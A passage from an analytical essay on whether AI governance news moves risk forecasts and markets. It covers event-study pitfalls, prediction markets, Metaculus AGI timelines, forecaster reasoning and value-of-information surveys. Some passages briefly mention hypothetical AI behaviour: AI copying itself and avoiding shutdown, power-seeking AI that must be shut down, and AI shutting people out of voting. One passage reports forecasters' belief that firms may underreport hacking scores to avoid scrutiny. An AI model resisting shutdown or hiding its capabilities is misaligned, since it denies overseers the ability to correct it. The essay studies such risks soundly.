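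Cohn, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Past is Prologue*, show what can go wrong without placebo dates. They used the standard test to check whether a "Blood Moon" lunar eclipse in January 2019 was worse for companies that invest heavily, and the effect was significant at the 5% level. But the same test found a significant relationship between investment and returns on 49% of trading days that year. When they compared the eclipse with 199 earlier periods, the result was no longer significant. Only 13% of papers of this kind in three leading finance journals over ten years made such a comparison.

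Placebo dates can only rule out chance, not a shared cause such as an alarming incident that prompts both legislation and higher risk forecasts. A better comparison would be with weeks in which an alarming incident occurred but legislators did nothing, if there are enough of them.

### Why regulation is hard to study this way

The economist G. William Schwert explained in 1981 how to apply event studies to regulation, and many studies have followed his approach, according to Chicago Booth's *How Eugene F. Fama Has Left His Mark on Industrial Organization*. MacKinlay nevertheless counts regulatory changes among the method's less successful applications. The method suits takeovers much better because they have a clear announcement date and a large effect. In a sample of 663 successful takeovers, shareholders of the target company gained more than 20% on average.

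A law usually passes after months of public debate, and share prices adjust gradually as it becomes more likely to pass. For example, if a law would reduce a company's value by 5%, and its chance of passing rises from 10% to 100% in nine equal steps, each step lowers the share price by only about 0.5%. MacKinlay calculates that a study with 20 independent observations would detect an effect that small only 20% of the time, even if random variation has a standard deviation of just 2%. The study would need more than 60 observations to have a 50% chance of detecting it.

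Schipper and Thompson, whose work MacKinlay describes, tried to get around the problem by finding the dates on which the chances of new merger regulations changed. Their results were mostly insignificant, which may be because the regulations didn't matter much to investors or because the news didn't arrive on particular days.

Even an official announcement with a precise date can contain little news. *When an Event Is Not an Event* cites a study of inflation-linked bonds in Israel in the 1970s, which found that 85% of the news in a consumer price announcement was already reflected in bond prices.

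A national law also affects every company on the same day. As the textbook chapter *Event studies* points out, the early studies looked at stock splits and earnings announcements, which happen to individual companies at different times and are largely independent. Fifty AI companies reacting to one law are not fifty independent observations. If each company's abnormal return has standard deviation σ and any two of them have correlation ρ, then the standard deviation of the average over N companies is:

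> σ × √[(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N]

If 50 companies each have a σ of 2% and are independent, their average has a standard deviation of 0.28%. If they instead have a correlation of 0.2, a value chosen for illustration, the standard deviation is 0.93%, which is what we'd get from fewer than five independent companies. A researcher who overlooks the correlation will think her estimate is more than three times as precise as it is.

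One solution is to combine the companies into a single portfolio and compare its movement on the day with its own history. The study then correctly counts each law as one observation, though this leaves few observations. Another is to compare companies more exposed to the law with companies less exposed. Cohn and colleagues found that this approach very often gives false positives. For some company characteristics, tests at the 1% level came out significant on nearly half of all days. Adjusting the standard errors for similarities within industries still left rates as high as 34%. So this comparison needs placebo dates too.

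A law has many possible event dates, so researchers can choose among them after seeing the data. A bill might have 20 milestones, including drafts, hearings, leaks and votes. If none of them had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be a 64% chance that at least one was significant at the 5% level. A researcher might then sincerely believe that this milestone was decisive. Different designs can also lead to different conclusions. Lamdin (1999), in *Event Studies of Regulation and New Results*, re-examined the 1971 ban on cigarette advertising on American radio and television and got results that conflicted with those of an earlier study.

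### Measuring surprise with a prediction market

If people were trading contracts on whether a policy would happen, their prices show how its chances changed from hour to hour. The researcher then doesn't have to guess what investors expected, or treat one date as *the* event. For the 2004 US election, Snowberg and colleagues estimated:

> change in share index = a + b × change in probability + error

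With half-hour periods, the estimate of b, the extra value of shares under Bush, was 2.1%, with a standard error of 0.5%. If the outcome were a risk forecast and the event a new law, b would be the difference between the two conditional forecasts in the previous section's working formula.

Wrong estimates of what people expected before each event can hide a real effect, even if they're right on average. An earlier study of presidential elections from 1928 to 1996 assumed that the Republican candidate always had a 50% chance of winning. Using that assumption, Snowberg and colleagues estimated that a Republican win raised share prices by 1.3%, which was not statistically significant. When they instead used prices from the betting markets of the time, the estimate was 3.0% and statistically significant.

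Prediction markets also help separate an event from other news in the same window. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in 2006, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld resigned. A conventional study could have concluded that the change of party control in the House raised or lowered share prices by more than 2%, depending on whether the window included his resignation. Using prediction markets, Snowberg and colleagues detected no effect from the change in the House and a fall of 0.2% from the change in the Senate.

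Prediction markets can also reveal leaks. Björkegren notes that a market on when OpenAI would release GPT-5 began to move on 3 August 2025, four days before the release.

Shared causes can still bias the estimate. When Snowberg and colleagues compared share prices with Bush's chances over the whole campaign, their estimates of the effect of a Bush win were as high as 24%, but on election night the estimate was about 2%. During the campaign, good economic news raised both share prices and Bush's chances. On election night people had already voted, so a rise in share prices could no longer help him.

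Comparing a year of AI risk forecasts with the price of a contract on AI legislation could give a similarly inflated number, because an incident like the attack on Hugging Face might raise both. The closest equivalent to election night would be a close vote in Congress, or a governor's last-minute decision on whether to sign a bill. Even then, b would include the effect of anything the decision reveals about what officials know, so it wouldn't be the law's causal effect.

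The method also depends on the right contract existing and enough people trading it. If the price is noisy, the estimate of b shrinks towards zero, as it did when researchers assumed 50% for every election.

### When the outcome is a forecast

For forecasts, the closest substitute for the market index is probably a similar question, on the same platform, that the policy shouldn't affect. The researcher also has to allow for the steady fall in a risk forecast as its fixed deadline approaches. If a catastrophe has a 20% chance of happening within four years, and the danger is constant, the forecast falls by about 0.4 percentage points a month, which could easily be mistaken for a benefit of a new law.

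Stale forecasts delay the reaction on Metaculus, as Andrews and Farboodi also expect, so a one-day window would miss most of the response. A researcher with the individual forecasts could look only at people who updated after the news, but they probably found it important, so their average change would exaggerate the effect on the whole crowd.

New forecasters can shift a median without anyone changing their mind. Imagine ten people who forecast AGI in 2030, 2031 and so on up to 2039, which makes the median 2034.5. A widely reported AI bill then draws in four new forecasters who all say 2029, and the median drops to 2032.5. To avoid this problem, the researcher should follow the same people before and after the news.

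Rounding hides small updates. In the previous section, the forecast falls from 4.7% to 4.0% after a surprising law, or from 4.1% to 4.0% after an expected one. On a site that shows whole percentages, the first fall looks like a drop from 5% to 4%, and the second is invisible.

A forecast can move for reasons unrelated to AI if the rules for resolving the question are ambiguous. If a moderator clarifies what counts as AGI in the same week that a law passes, the change in the forecast mixes the two effects. Even clear rules may not match what the researcher cares about. The Metaculus question that Andrews and Farboodi use requires a single system that passes a demanding Turing test, does well on knowledge tests and has general robotic abilities. A forecaster who thinks robotics will take longest could reasonably keep the same date after learning that a law will delay chatbots by a year.

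Thin trading is a problem for prediction markets on obscure policies. The last recorded price may be several days old, and it may also move when nobody has learned anything new. If buyers offer 28 cents and sellers want 34, the recorded price falls six cents whenever a sale follows a purchase. The midpoint, 31 cents, is a better measure. MacKinlay reports that infrequent trading makes little difference in most studies of shares, but a contract on an AI bill might go for days without a trade.

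### How small a shift could a study detect?

The following calculation is only an illustration. Suppose the median date of a timeline forecast varies over an event window with a standard deviation of 6 months, for reasons unconnected to the event. With n independent events and the usual 5% significance level, the smallest average shift that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is approximately:

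> (1.96 + 0.84) × 6 months / √n

The 1.96 is the threshold for significance and the 0.84 provides the 80% chance, which statisticians call power.

| Independent events | Smallest detectable shift |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16.8 months |
| 10 | 5.3 months |
| 40 | 2.7 months |
| 283 | 1.0 month |

The figure for ten events is closer to 6 months if the researcher also has to estimate the standard deviation from those events.

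A licensing law that delays AI by six months would be a drastic policy. If forecasters gave the law a 30% chance of passing, its passage should move their median forecast later by roughly 70% of six months, or 4.2 months. A study of ten such laws would detect the effect about 60% of the time. If forecasters instead gave each law a 90% chance, the shift would be about 0.6 months, and the study would find a significant result about 6% of the time, hardly more often than if the laws had no effect.

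If a study of ten events finds no average shift, the true shift could still be up to about 3.7 months in either direction, so the result doesn't show that governance news is irrelevant. Statistically significant results from such a small study are also likely to overstate the shift. If the true shift is 2 months, an estimate has to be nearly twice that to be significant.

### The crowded calendar of September 2026

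The calculation above assumes that the events are independent, but in September 2026 they weren't. Amodei's essay calling for slower AI development came out on Saturday 12 September, and Trump dismissed such calls on Monday 14 September. American stock exchanges are closed at weekends, so if the dismissal came before trading ended on Monday, both events are part of the same daily return, from Friday's close to Monday's. A 1% fall could mean that the essay lowered prices by 3% and the dismissal raised them by 2%, or that only one of them mattered. Better statistics can't separate the two effects using that return alone. A prediction market that stays open at weekends might have a price from Sunday, between the two events.

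Wider windows make this problem worse. A window of 15 trading days on either side of 14 September runs from 21 August to 5 October, so it includes every trading day in September and any other AI news from that month, such as Obernolte's mid-September remarks about a hearing on the FRONTIER Act. Two events ten trading days apart share 21 of the 31 days in their windows. The regression on event-day indicators can separate their effects only if we assume that both events have the same pattern of effects, which makes little sense when one is a call to slow down and the other is a refusal to do so.

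Counting the whole month as one observation would be safer. A researcher who wants ten independent events then needs about ten such months.

### A checklist for judging a study

- Look for the rule that produced the list of events, and for events that fit the rule but aren't on the list.
- Check whether each date is when the public first heard the news, and whether there is a forecast from just before it that shows how much people already expected.
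- Count the independent events. Fifty companies reacting to one law, or three announcements in a week, are closer to one observation.
- See what else happened during the windows, especially anything that could have prompted both the policy and the change in the outcome.
- Find out how many outcomes and windows the researchers tried. Andrews and Farboodi, for instance, correct their *p*-values for having tested bonds of many different maturities.
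- Prefer results that come with placebo dates, and ask whether those dates resemble the real ones in everything except the event.
- Check whether the result depends on a few events. Andrews and Farboodi repeat their analysis without some of the releases, to make sure that no one, two or three of them account for the pattern.
- If the study found nothing, work out the smallest effect it could have detected.
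- If the outcome is a forecast, make sure that the same people answered the same question, with the same wording, before and after the news.

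## What forecasting platforms and expert panels did around governance news

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful AI models to share safety test results with the US government. Later that week, Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit. More than a week after the announcements, Ulrik Horn looked at four Metaculus questions to see whether forecasters now thought AI was less risky. He saw no significant fall in their estimates of the risk, and thought the estimates might have gone up.

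Horn acknowledged that his check was rough. He eyeballed only the last stretch of each graph and couldn't make out daily changes. He suggested that anyone making a big decision do more rigorous work. He also suspected that his optimism had followed the media coverage more than any real change in the danger.

Another commenter suggested several explanations, each of which would produce a different pattern in the data. If forecasters needed more time, the estimates would have kept falling over the following weeks, and the first people to return to the questions would have lowered their numbers while old forecasts held the median up. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, points out that long-range questions give forecasters few chances to predict, check the result and improve. Hardly anyone has practice judging how much a summit should change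 a forecast for 2100.

Awkward resolution criteria could have kept the forecasts flat even if people had privately become more optimistic. A researcher could test this by comparing questions about the same danger that have different criteria. If only the questions with awkward criteria stayed flat, the criteria are probably the reason.

Forecasters may also have already accounted for the government action in their forecasts. If they thought an order like Biden's was likely, the signing may have warranted a fall too small for Horn to see on a graph. Checking this requires a forecast of the policy from before the announcement.

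Or new forecasters may have joined, perhaps because of the same headlines, and pushed the estimates up. Tracking only the people who had forecast before October would show whether that explains the rise.

The commenter advised Horn to keep his initial optimism and trust Metaculus less. But the flat forecast has so many possible explanations that it is a poor reason to distrust the forecasters or dismiss the policies.

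### Metaculus timelines from 2020 to 2026

Two old Metaculus questions provide a longer record. In *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, Anthony (2020) asked when a system would first meet four criteria, including a Turing test and an exam. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) sets a harder target that includes robotics, and Andrews and Farboodi use its revisions to classify AI model releases. The table shows the median for each question at various dates. It lists governance news beside the dates for orientation, not to suggest that the news caused the changes.

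| Reading | Weakly general AI | General AI | Governance news since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2051 | – | – |
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | – |
| Mid-2023 | January 2026 | – | European Parliament adopts its position on the AI Act |
| November 2023 | February 2026 | – | US executive order and UK summit |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | 2031 | EU adopts the AI Act |
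| February 2025 | – | April 2030 | Trump revokes Biden's order |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 | AI Act duties for general-purpose models begin |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | California's frontier AI law |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | New York's and Illinois' laws |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Amodei's call to slow down, White House Accord |

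The largest forecast revision came before most of the governance news. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported in 2023 that the median forecast date for weakly general AI was about 25 years earlier than it had been in early 2020.

After that the date kept moving later, but it stayed roughly two years away. It was 27 months away in November 2023, 24 on Metaculus in December 2024, 20 in August 2025 and 25 in July 2026. Someone could compare these delays with the timing of the AI Act and the state laws and conclude that regulation was slowing AI down.

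However, the median would have moved later even if forecasters had learned only that no such system had arrived yet. On 31 August 2025, Metaculus forecasters put 25% of their probability before 9 January 2026, 50% before 19 April 2027 and 75% before 5 June 2030. Once 9 January 2026 had passed without such a system, they should have dropped the first 25% and scaled up the rest. The new median would then be the date by which they had originally given a 62.5% chance. Linear interpolation between the old median and the upper quartile puts that date at about November 2028, some 19 months after the old median. The actual median in July 2026 was August 2028, so governance news isn't needed to explain the change. Governance could still have caused a real delay that faster technical progress offset.

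Between 26 July and 26 October 2026, the Metaculus median date for weakly general AI moved earlier by almost 12 months, and the median date for general AI by about two years. In those three months, Amodei urged developers to slow down and the White House Accord was the main new policy, but companies also released new models.

Some of the October forecasts also appear stale. The lower quartile for weakly general AI was 23 September 2026, so forecasters put a quarter of their probability on dates that had passed at least a month earlier. Some may believe an existing system already qualifies and only the formal tests are missing. Others have probably not looked at the question for a while.

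New forecasters can also move the median. From about February to 9 August 2025, the number of people who had forecast general AI on Metaculus rose from 1,499 to 1,741, and the median moved from April 2030 to July 2032. The 242 newcomers made up 14% of the August crowd. Suppose everyone counted equally and all the newcomers expected very late dates. The new median would then be at the 58th percentile of the February distribution, or around late 2032 if we again interpolate linearly between the median and the upper quartile. In this extreme case, newcomers could have produced the whole shift without anybody changing their mind. They can't explain much of the change in the weakly general AI forecast that summer, because that question had 1,663 forecasters in mid-July and only 11 more by the end of August.

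### How surprising were the laws?

Forecasts of the legislation itself show that an official vote can contain little news. Schoenegger (2021) opened the Metaculus question *When will the EU pass the AI Act?* more than two years before the law was adopted. The crowd's final median was 30 May 2024, and the question resolved as 21 May. By then negotiators had agreed on the text and the European Parliament had approved it, so the remaining doubt was mostly about the week of adoption. Forecasters must have made nearly all of their updates before the formal vote, though the final median alone doesn't show when.

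Forecasters were just as sure that the EU AI Act would regulate foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. On *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* (Beck, Aldred and Morrison, 2023), the crowd's last forecast was 99%, and the question resolved "yes" in July 2024.

An earlier step was less certain. In Metaculus' *Will the EU Parliament endorse a negotiating mandate for the AI Act* (2023), 33 forecasters gave a 62% chance that the parliament would do so before 16 June of that year, and it did. The vote raised the probability of that step by 38 percentage points, but it should have raised the probability of the AI Act becoming law by much less, because the Act could easily have survived a vote a few weeks late.

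Forecasters were almost sure that the US Congress would not pass AI regulation in 2025. In January, Metaculus' *Will the US pass a federal bill on AI regulation* had a 5% chance of a bill passing by the end of the year, from only four forecasters. By October the forecast was 2%. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates ...* asked a similar question, and its consensus was 1% in both July and early December. When the year ended without a law, forecasters had to update by only about one percentage point, rather than the 99 that a new law would have required.

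So forecasters had little reason to change their risk estimates on the day the EU adopted its law or the day the American deadline passed. They may have done so much earlier, as they became convinced that Europe would legislate and America wouldn't.

One pair of Metaculus forecasts directly addresses how restraint would affect AGI timelines. *3 AI labs constrain capabilities before 2026?* asked when AGI would arrive if three AI companies held back their systems' capabilities before 2026, and when it would arrive if they didn't. The medians were May 2030 with restraint and April 2028 without, a gap of 25 months. The condition resolved "no", so Metaculus annulled the forecast that assumed restraint.

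A forecaster who shared these views and thought restraint unlikely would have moved her median by almost two years if restraint had happened, but hardly at all when the deadline passed without it. However, only 15 people took part, and even without restraint they expected AGI earlier than the larger crowd did at any date in the table. As with any pair of conditional forecasts, the gap between them isn't simply the delay that restraint would cause.

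Such conditional questions are rare. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains that prediction markets have to refund bets when the condition isn't met, and that these questions attract fewer customers than sports betting. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to produce more of them. An official who hears only that an event has a 20% chance of happening doesn't know whether any of her decisions would change that chance.

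### The reasons forecasters give

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland work at the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI development. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the median dates for AGI that they gave at various times between 2018 and January 2026, with reasons for many of the changes. None of the reasons is a law, a summit or a company's safety policy.

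Kokotajlo's median was 2027 from December 2022 until January 2025, a period that included Biden's order, the British summit and the adoption of the AI Act. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because of an argument about the gap between doing well on benchmarks and doing real work. He added that a slowdown in the gains from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, had probably shaped his intuitions. In November 2025 he explained that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*, and by January 2026 his median was December 2030.

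Lifland's median forecast went from 2060 in 2021 to 2050 in July 2022, after AI did much better on mathematics and knowledge tests than he'd expected. In 2024 he moved it from 2038 to 2035. He can't fully remember why, but thinks it was partly from spending time around people with shorter timelines. His median reached 2031 in April 2025, then moved back to 2035, largely because he and his colleagues corrected their forecasting model and later built a new one.

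In the Metaculus table, the median date for weakly general AI moved six months later between the end of August and the end of October 2025. California adopted its law during that period, but the shift may instead reflect the pace of the technology, which Kokotajlo gave as his reason for pushing back his own forecast that autumn.

Policy may have influenced the forecasts even though it isn't on the list. Lifland and Kokotajlo may have expected governments to do roughly what they did, and people don't report an expectation that comes true as a reason for changing their mind. They are also just two forecasters who work closely together.

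Metaculus users could also list such reasons. In October 2025, the "key factors" on Anthony's question included one item about regulation, which covered grid and permitting delays as well as export controls on advanced chips and memory. It had no votes, while an item about an AI becoming a student at an arts university in Vienna had 22, so the ranking deserves little weight.

Some forecasters take political reactions into account, but this doesn't always help. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast what would happen by the end of 2025. Their median forecast for the best score on Cybench, a test made up of cybersecurity competition tasks, was 62%, but the actual best score was 82%. Only a few dozen people explained their answers, but many of them thought companies would avoid reporting high scores because a model that looked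 good at hacking would invite scrutiny. Epoch AI considers this one of two likely reasons for the error. The other is that respondents saw the test as hard and didn't extrapolate existing trends.

The same respondents overestimated public alarm. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem, but the figure was about 0.6%. Three quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job would have extremely bad results, so they may have expected the public to become as worried as they were.

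Company policy also affected the survey more directly. One question asked whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of the risk from AI persuasion, and the median forecast was a 40% chance. The question never got an answer because OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework in April 2025, which left no rating to raise. Anyone who uses a company's risk rating to measure danger also has to forecast whether the company will keep using that rating.

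The Forecasting Research Institute's panel can't fill the gap yet, with only two readings of how much its experts expect AI to affect society.

### Forecasts that leave policy out

The wording of a question can prevent governance news from having any effect on forecasts. Suppose survey respondents have to estimate the date of AGI *assuming that progress is as fast as technically feasible*. A respondent who expects a licensing law to delay AI has to leave that delay out of her estimate.

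For example, she might give a 50% chance of AGI by 2032 if nobody slows the work down and 35% if a licensing law passes. When the law's chance of passing rises from 20% to 60%, her overall forecast falls from 47% to 41%, but her answer to the survey remains 50%. That answer would change only if she also learned something about the technology from the news, in which case it might well shift toward an earlier date. Someone comparing two waves of such a survey could then conclude that forecasters expect regulation to speed up AI, when the survey gave them no opportunity to report a delay.

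A February 2026 survey of people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in work on catastrophic risk, excluded policy less completely. It defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, based on feasibility rather than adoption. Under this definition, a ban on AI doctors wouldn't affect the date AGI arrives, because AI could still do the job, but a law that delayed training the necessary model would.

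The organisers published the answers of the 59 people who agreed to share them. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033 and a 25% chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose control of its future before 2100. People who expected AGI earlier tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in timelines account for about 6% of the variation in their risk estimates. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.48 to just above zero, so there may be no relationship in the wider group.

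The correlation might be stronger in a more varied group. Half of the respondents gave dates for AGI between 2031 and 2036, and such a narrow range tends to weaken a correlation. The summit was by invitation, and people who think AGI is a century away rarely become leaders in preventing AI catastrophes. The survey is still a reason not to convert a timeline update into a risk update by a fixed formula. The middle half of the risk estimates ran from 14% to 50%, so people who agree closely about when AGI will arrive can disagree by a factor of three or more about the risk.

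The correlation also doesn't show how one person would react to news. Someone who thinks a new law gives researchers an extra year might lower her risk estimate a lot, even if colleagues with timelines a year longer than hers aren't noticeably more optimistic.

When asked which fields most need significantly more resources, the respondents put advocacy, policy and governance, and campaigns aimed at companies near the top. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth out of 14. Respondents with these priorities presumably think good policy would greatly reduce the risk, but the organisers didn't ask them to estimate the risk with and without it. If the organisers asked for both estimates and repeated the survey after a major law passed, they could compare the respondents' actual updates with the ones their earlier answers implied.

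### When a forecast becomes news

Forecasts can also be news, and reporters don't always get them right. After Kokotajlo and Lifland published a new model in December 2025, several newspapers reported that the experts had pushed back their predicted dates for disaster. The AI Futures Project objected to articles in the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, *Inc*, the *Daily Mirror* and the *Washington Post*. Some wrongly implied that the forecasters had been confident AGI would arrive in 2027. Some treated the default output of the project's website as Kokotajlo's view, when it used Lifland's assumptions.

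The articles' most consequential mistake was to compare a mode with a median. *AI 2027* roughly followed the mode of its authors' forecast, the year they then considered most likely, and the articles compared that with a newer figure based on medians. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 10% in 2030 and 45% later. Her mode is 2027 and her median is 2030. A reporter who quotes her mode one year and her median the next will report a three-year delay even if her forecast hasn't changed.

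From April 2025 to January 2026, Kokotajlo's median had in fact moved later by about two and a half years, and Lifland's by about three and a half. Anyone using such an article as evidence should look up the same forecaster's old and new medians for the same milestone.

Even an accurate report may contain no new evidence. When The Decoder reported that Metaculus forecasters expected weak human-like AI in January 2026, it was summarizing other people's opinions. That could reasonably influence someone who had never heard them, but a forecaster who had already seen the median learned nothing about AI from the article. If she moved her forecast closer to the median anyway and entered the new date on Metaculus, the crowd would look more certain without any new evidence.

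Published probabilities may also change what people do. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, argues that a prediction market price can coordinate donors, journalists and officials because each of them knows that the others have seen it. He thinks a price is most influential when it is public and easy to understand, when a change in it lasts, and when people consider the market credible. His evidence comes from elections. During the June 2024 debate between Biden and Trump, the price of a contract on a Trump victory jumped about 11 cents, but four hours later it was only 2 cents above where it started. After the attempt to assassinate Trump in July, the price rose by about the same amount and stayed there.

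Nechepurenko's index combines how long a price change lasts, how much traders agree and how many traders are behind the change. He estimates a score of about 0.15 for the debate and 0.68 for the assassination attempt, though he had to judge some of the inputs without exact data. A high score predicts influence but doesn't show that anybody acted differently. He also cites earlier research which found that the effects of public forecasts on behaviour are mixed and often overstated.

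AI timelines only partly meet his conditions. Changes in them can last for months, but politicians can choose between a median of 2030 from Metaculus and 2050 from the expert panel, so people are unlikely to coordinate around either. A forecast of whether a particular bill will pass is easier to understand and could have more influence on donors or lobbyists, who might give up on a bill because the market gives it a 5% chance.

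If publishing a risk forecast makes legislation more likely, the forecaster has to account for that in the forecast. Suppose she thinks the risk is 20% without a law and 10% with one, and that the law's chance of passing is twice the risk she publishes. If she publishes 20%, the law has a 40% chance of passing, so the risk is really 16%. The only figure she can publish that matches the resulting risk is about 16.7%, which gives the law about a 33% chance. If the law passes, her forecast should fall to 10%, unless the vote also gives her new evidence about the danger.

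## What forecasters say would move them, and how they revise when tested

A chart of a forecast over time shows when people changed their minds, but seldom why. Researchers have therefore asked forecasters in advance which events would change their estimates and by how much, and have studied how they respond to news. Some of the questions asked in advance are about AI risk, but most of the evidence on actual revisions comes from laboratory tasks, geopolitics and language models.

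### Questions that experts expect to matter

For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and 3 superforecasters about the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. Each interviewee gave a probability, described events that would change it, and then, for each event, estimated the probability again assuming the event had happened. A conditional tree is a diagram of these answers, in which each branch shows the risk if an event does or doesn't happen. Interviewees had to choose events they considered at least 10% likely, which ruled out dramatic but far-fetched ones. They could win $1,000 for producing one of the most informative questions.

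The researchers turned the interviews into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute rating each one, then about 20 minutes on each of a smaller set. Counting some later additions, superforecasters fully rated 13 questions from the interviews and 10 popular ones from Metaculus and Manifold. Eleven experts worried about AI also rated a few questions each. On average, the superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% and the experts at 16.8%.

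The ratings measure value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to one question to reduce her uncertainty about another. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, write it as:

> value of information = H(p) − [q × H(p₁) + (1 − q) × H(p₀)]

Here p is her current estimate of the risk, q is the chance that the event happens, and p₁ and p₀ are her estimates of the risk if it does and doesn't happen. H measures uncertainty in bits:

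> H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

H(x) equals 1 when x is 50%, and zero when x is 0% or 100%. A question can be worth at most H(p), because that is what the forecaster would gain by learning whether extinction happens. McCaslin and colleagues therefore report each score as a percentage of H(p).

One superforecaster put the risk of extinction at 0.1%, but would raise that to 10% if, by 2030, AI systems shut large numbers of people out of voting, travel, housing or their own money. The forecaster gave this event a 0.5% chance. It therefore contributes 0.5% × 10% = 0.05 percentage points, half of the total risk, and the estimate would fall to about 0.05% if the event didn't happen. Learning whether it happened would reduce the forecaster's uncertainty from 0.01141 bits to 0.00855 bits on average. This reduction of 0.00286 bits is 25% of the maximum possible reduction.

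### How policy ranked against capabilities and incidents

These are the average scores for some of the questions, as percentages of the maximum:

| Question | Superforecasters | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the global response is ineffective, by 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of voting, travel, housing or their money, by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
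| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers have to shut down an expensive AI that seeks power, by 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Huge spending on computing, AI hard to align, little political attention to safety, by 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AGI that is reliably aligned, by 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| A machine matches human experts in a broad test, before 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |
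| The US limits computing capacity, before 2050 | 0.13% | Not asked |

An aligned AI is one that pursues the goals its developers intend.

The only question purely about regulation, which came from Metaculus, was whether any level of American government would legally limit how much computing power people or companies can have. It ranked 17th out of 23 with the superforecasters. A law about transparency or safety testing wouldn't count, so the ranking is poor evidence about laws like the one in Illinois.

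The superforecasters didn't necessarily score milestones in AI capability higher than policy. They gave human-machine parity almost the same score as the limits on computing, and generally learned most from questions about serious harm. The experts cared more about parity and alignment. Nobody asked them about the computing limits, so we don't know how they would rank policy against capabilities.

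Some questions also combine politics with other conditions. The superforecasters' top question requires both a million deaths and a global response that a panel of experts considers ineffective. One of the experts' favourites requires high spending, difficult alignment and little political attention. The researchers measured political attention by comparing how often members of Congress mention AI safety with how often they mentioned Covid in 2021. The scores don't show how much of the information comes from the political condition.

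A forecaster can give a policy question a low score and still think the policy is valuable. The earlier forecaster, for example, gives a law a 30% chance of passing and puts the risk at 4% if it passes and 5% if it doesn't. She thinks the law would remove a fifth of the danger. But the formula gives the question of whether it passes only 0.13% of the maximum score, the same as the limits on computing, because the answer would leave her almost as unsure as before about whether the harm will occur.

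The law that passes mostly in dangerous worlds is much more informative. Its passage raises the forecast from 4.45% to 6.9% and its failure lowers it to 3.0%, which gives a score of 2.2%, enough to rank third in the superforecasters' column. On this measure, news of a law is far more useful when people can learn something about AI from it than when the law only makes AI somewhat safer.

Among questions about events by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as those from the platforms, a statistically significant difference. But the ranking of individual questions is unreliable, because none of the differences between them was statistically significant. The question about people being shut out of voting, for example, scored 3.55% mainly because of the forecaster who rated it at 25%. The other seven averaged about 0.5%.

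The same people also gave inconsistent ratings. McCaslin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.03 between the one-minute ratings of the 2030 questions and the 20-minute ratings made two months later. The forecaster who gave the 25% rating had previously given the same question 1.8%. Some ratings may have changed because of real news, longer thought or, for a few questions, new wording. Ratings of questions about 2050 and later were much more stable. Still, a forecaster's statement that a 2030 event would greatly change her mind may not be true two months later.

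Conditional forecasts are also hard to make. Many participants at first gave answers implying that an event and extinction together were more likely than extinction alone. The survey software prompted them to correct such answers, but it could only check whether the numbers were possible, not whether participants would really change their forecasts that way if the event happened.

### Why near-term news closes so little of the gap

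In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, mostly superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about it. They looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

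The two groups hardly converged. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar organisation would discover that an AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of participants, learning the answer would reduce the gap by about 5% on average, from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points.

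Much of the disagreement is about what happens after 2030. Both groups were almost 90% sure that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work. But the concerned group's median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. A sceptic who expects that change in the 25th century won't learn much about it from a test result in 2029.

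The groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' best questions were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. A single piece of news could change one group's estimates without changing the other's. For example, a law requiring companies to publish safety plans might interest someone who worries that developers are neglecting alignment, but it would mean little to someone who doubts that AI could kill everybody.

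The no-drift property also limits how likely a rational forecaster can think a large revision is. If her estimate is 0.12%, she can give at most a 0.6% chance to it ever reaching 20%. The institute similarly says that if one question could settle most of a large disagreement between the groups, they would probably disagree less already.

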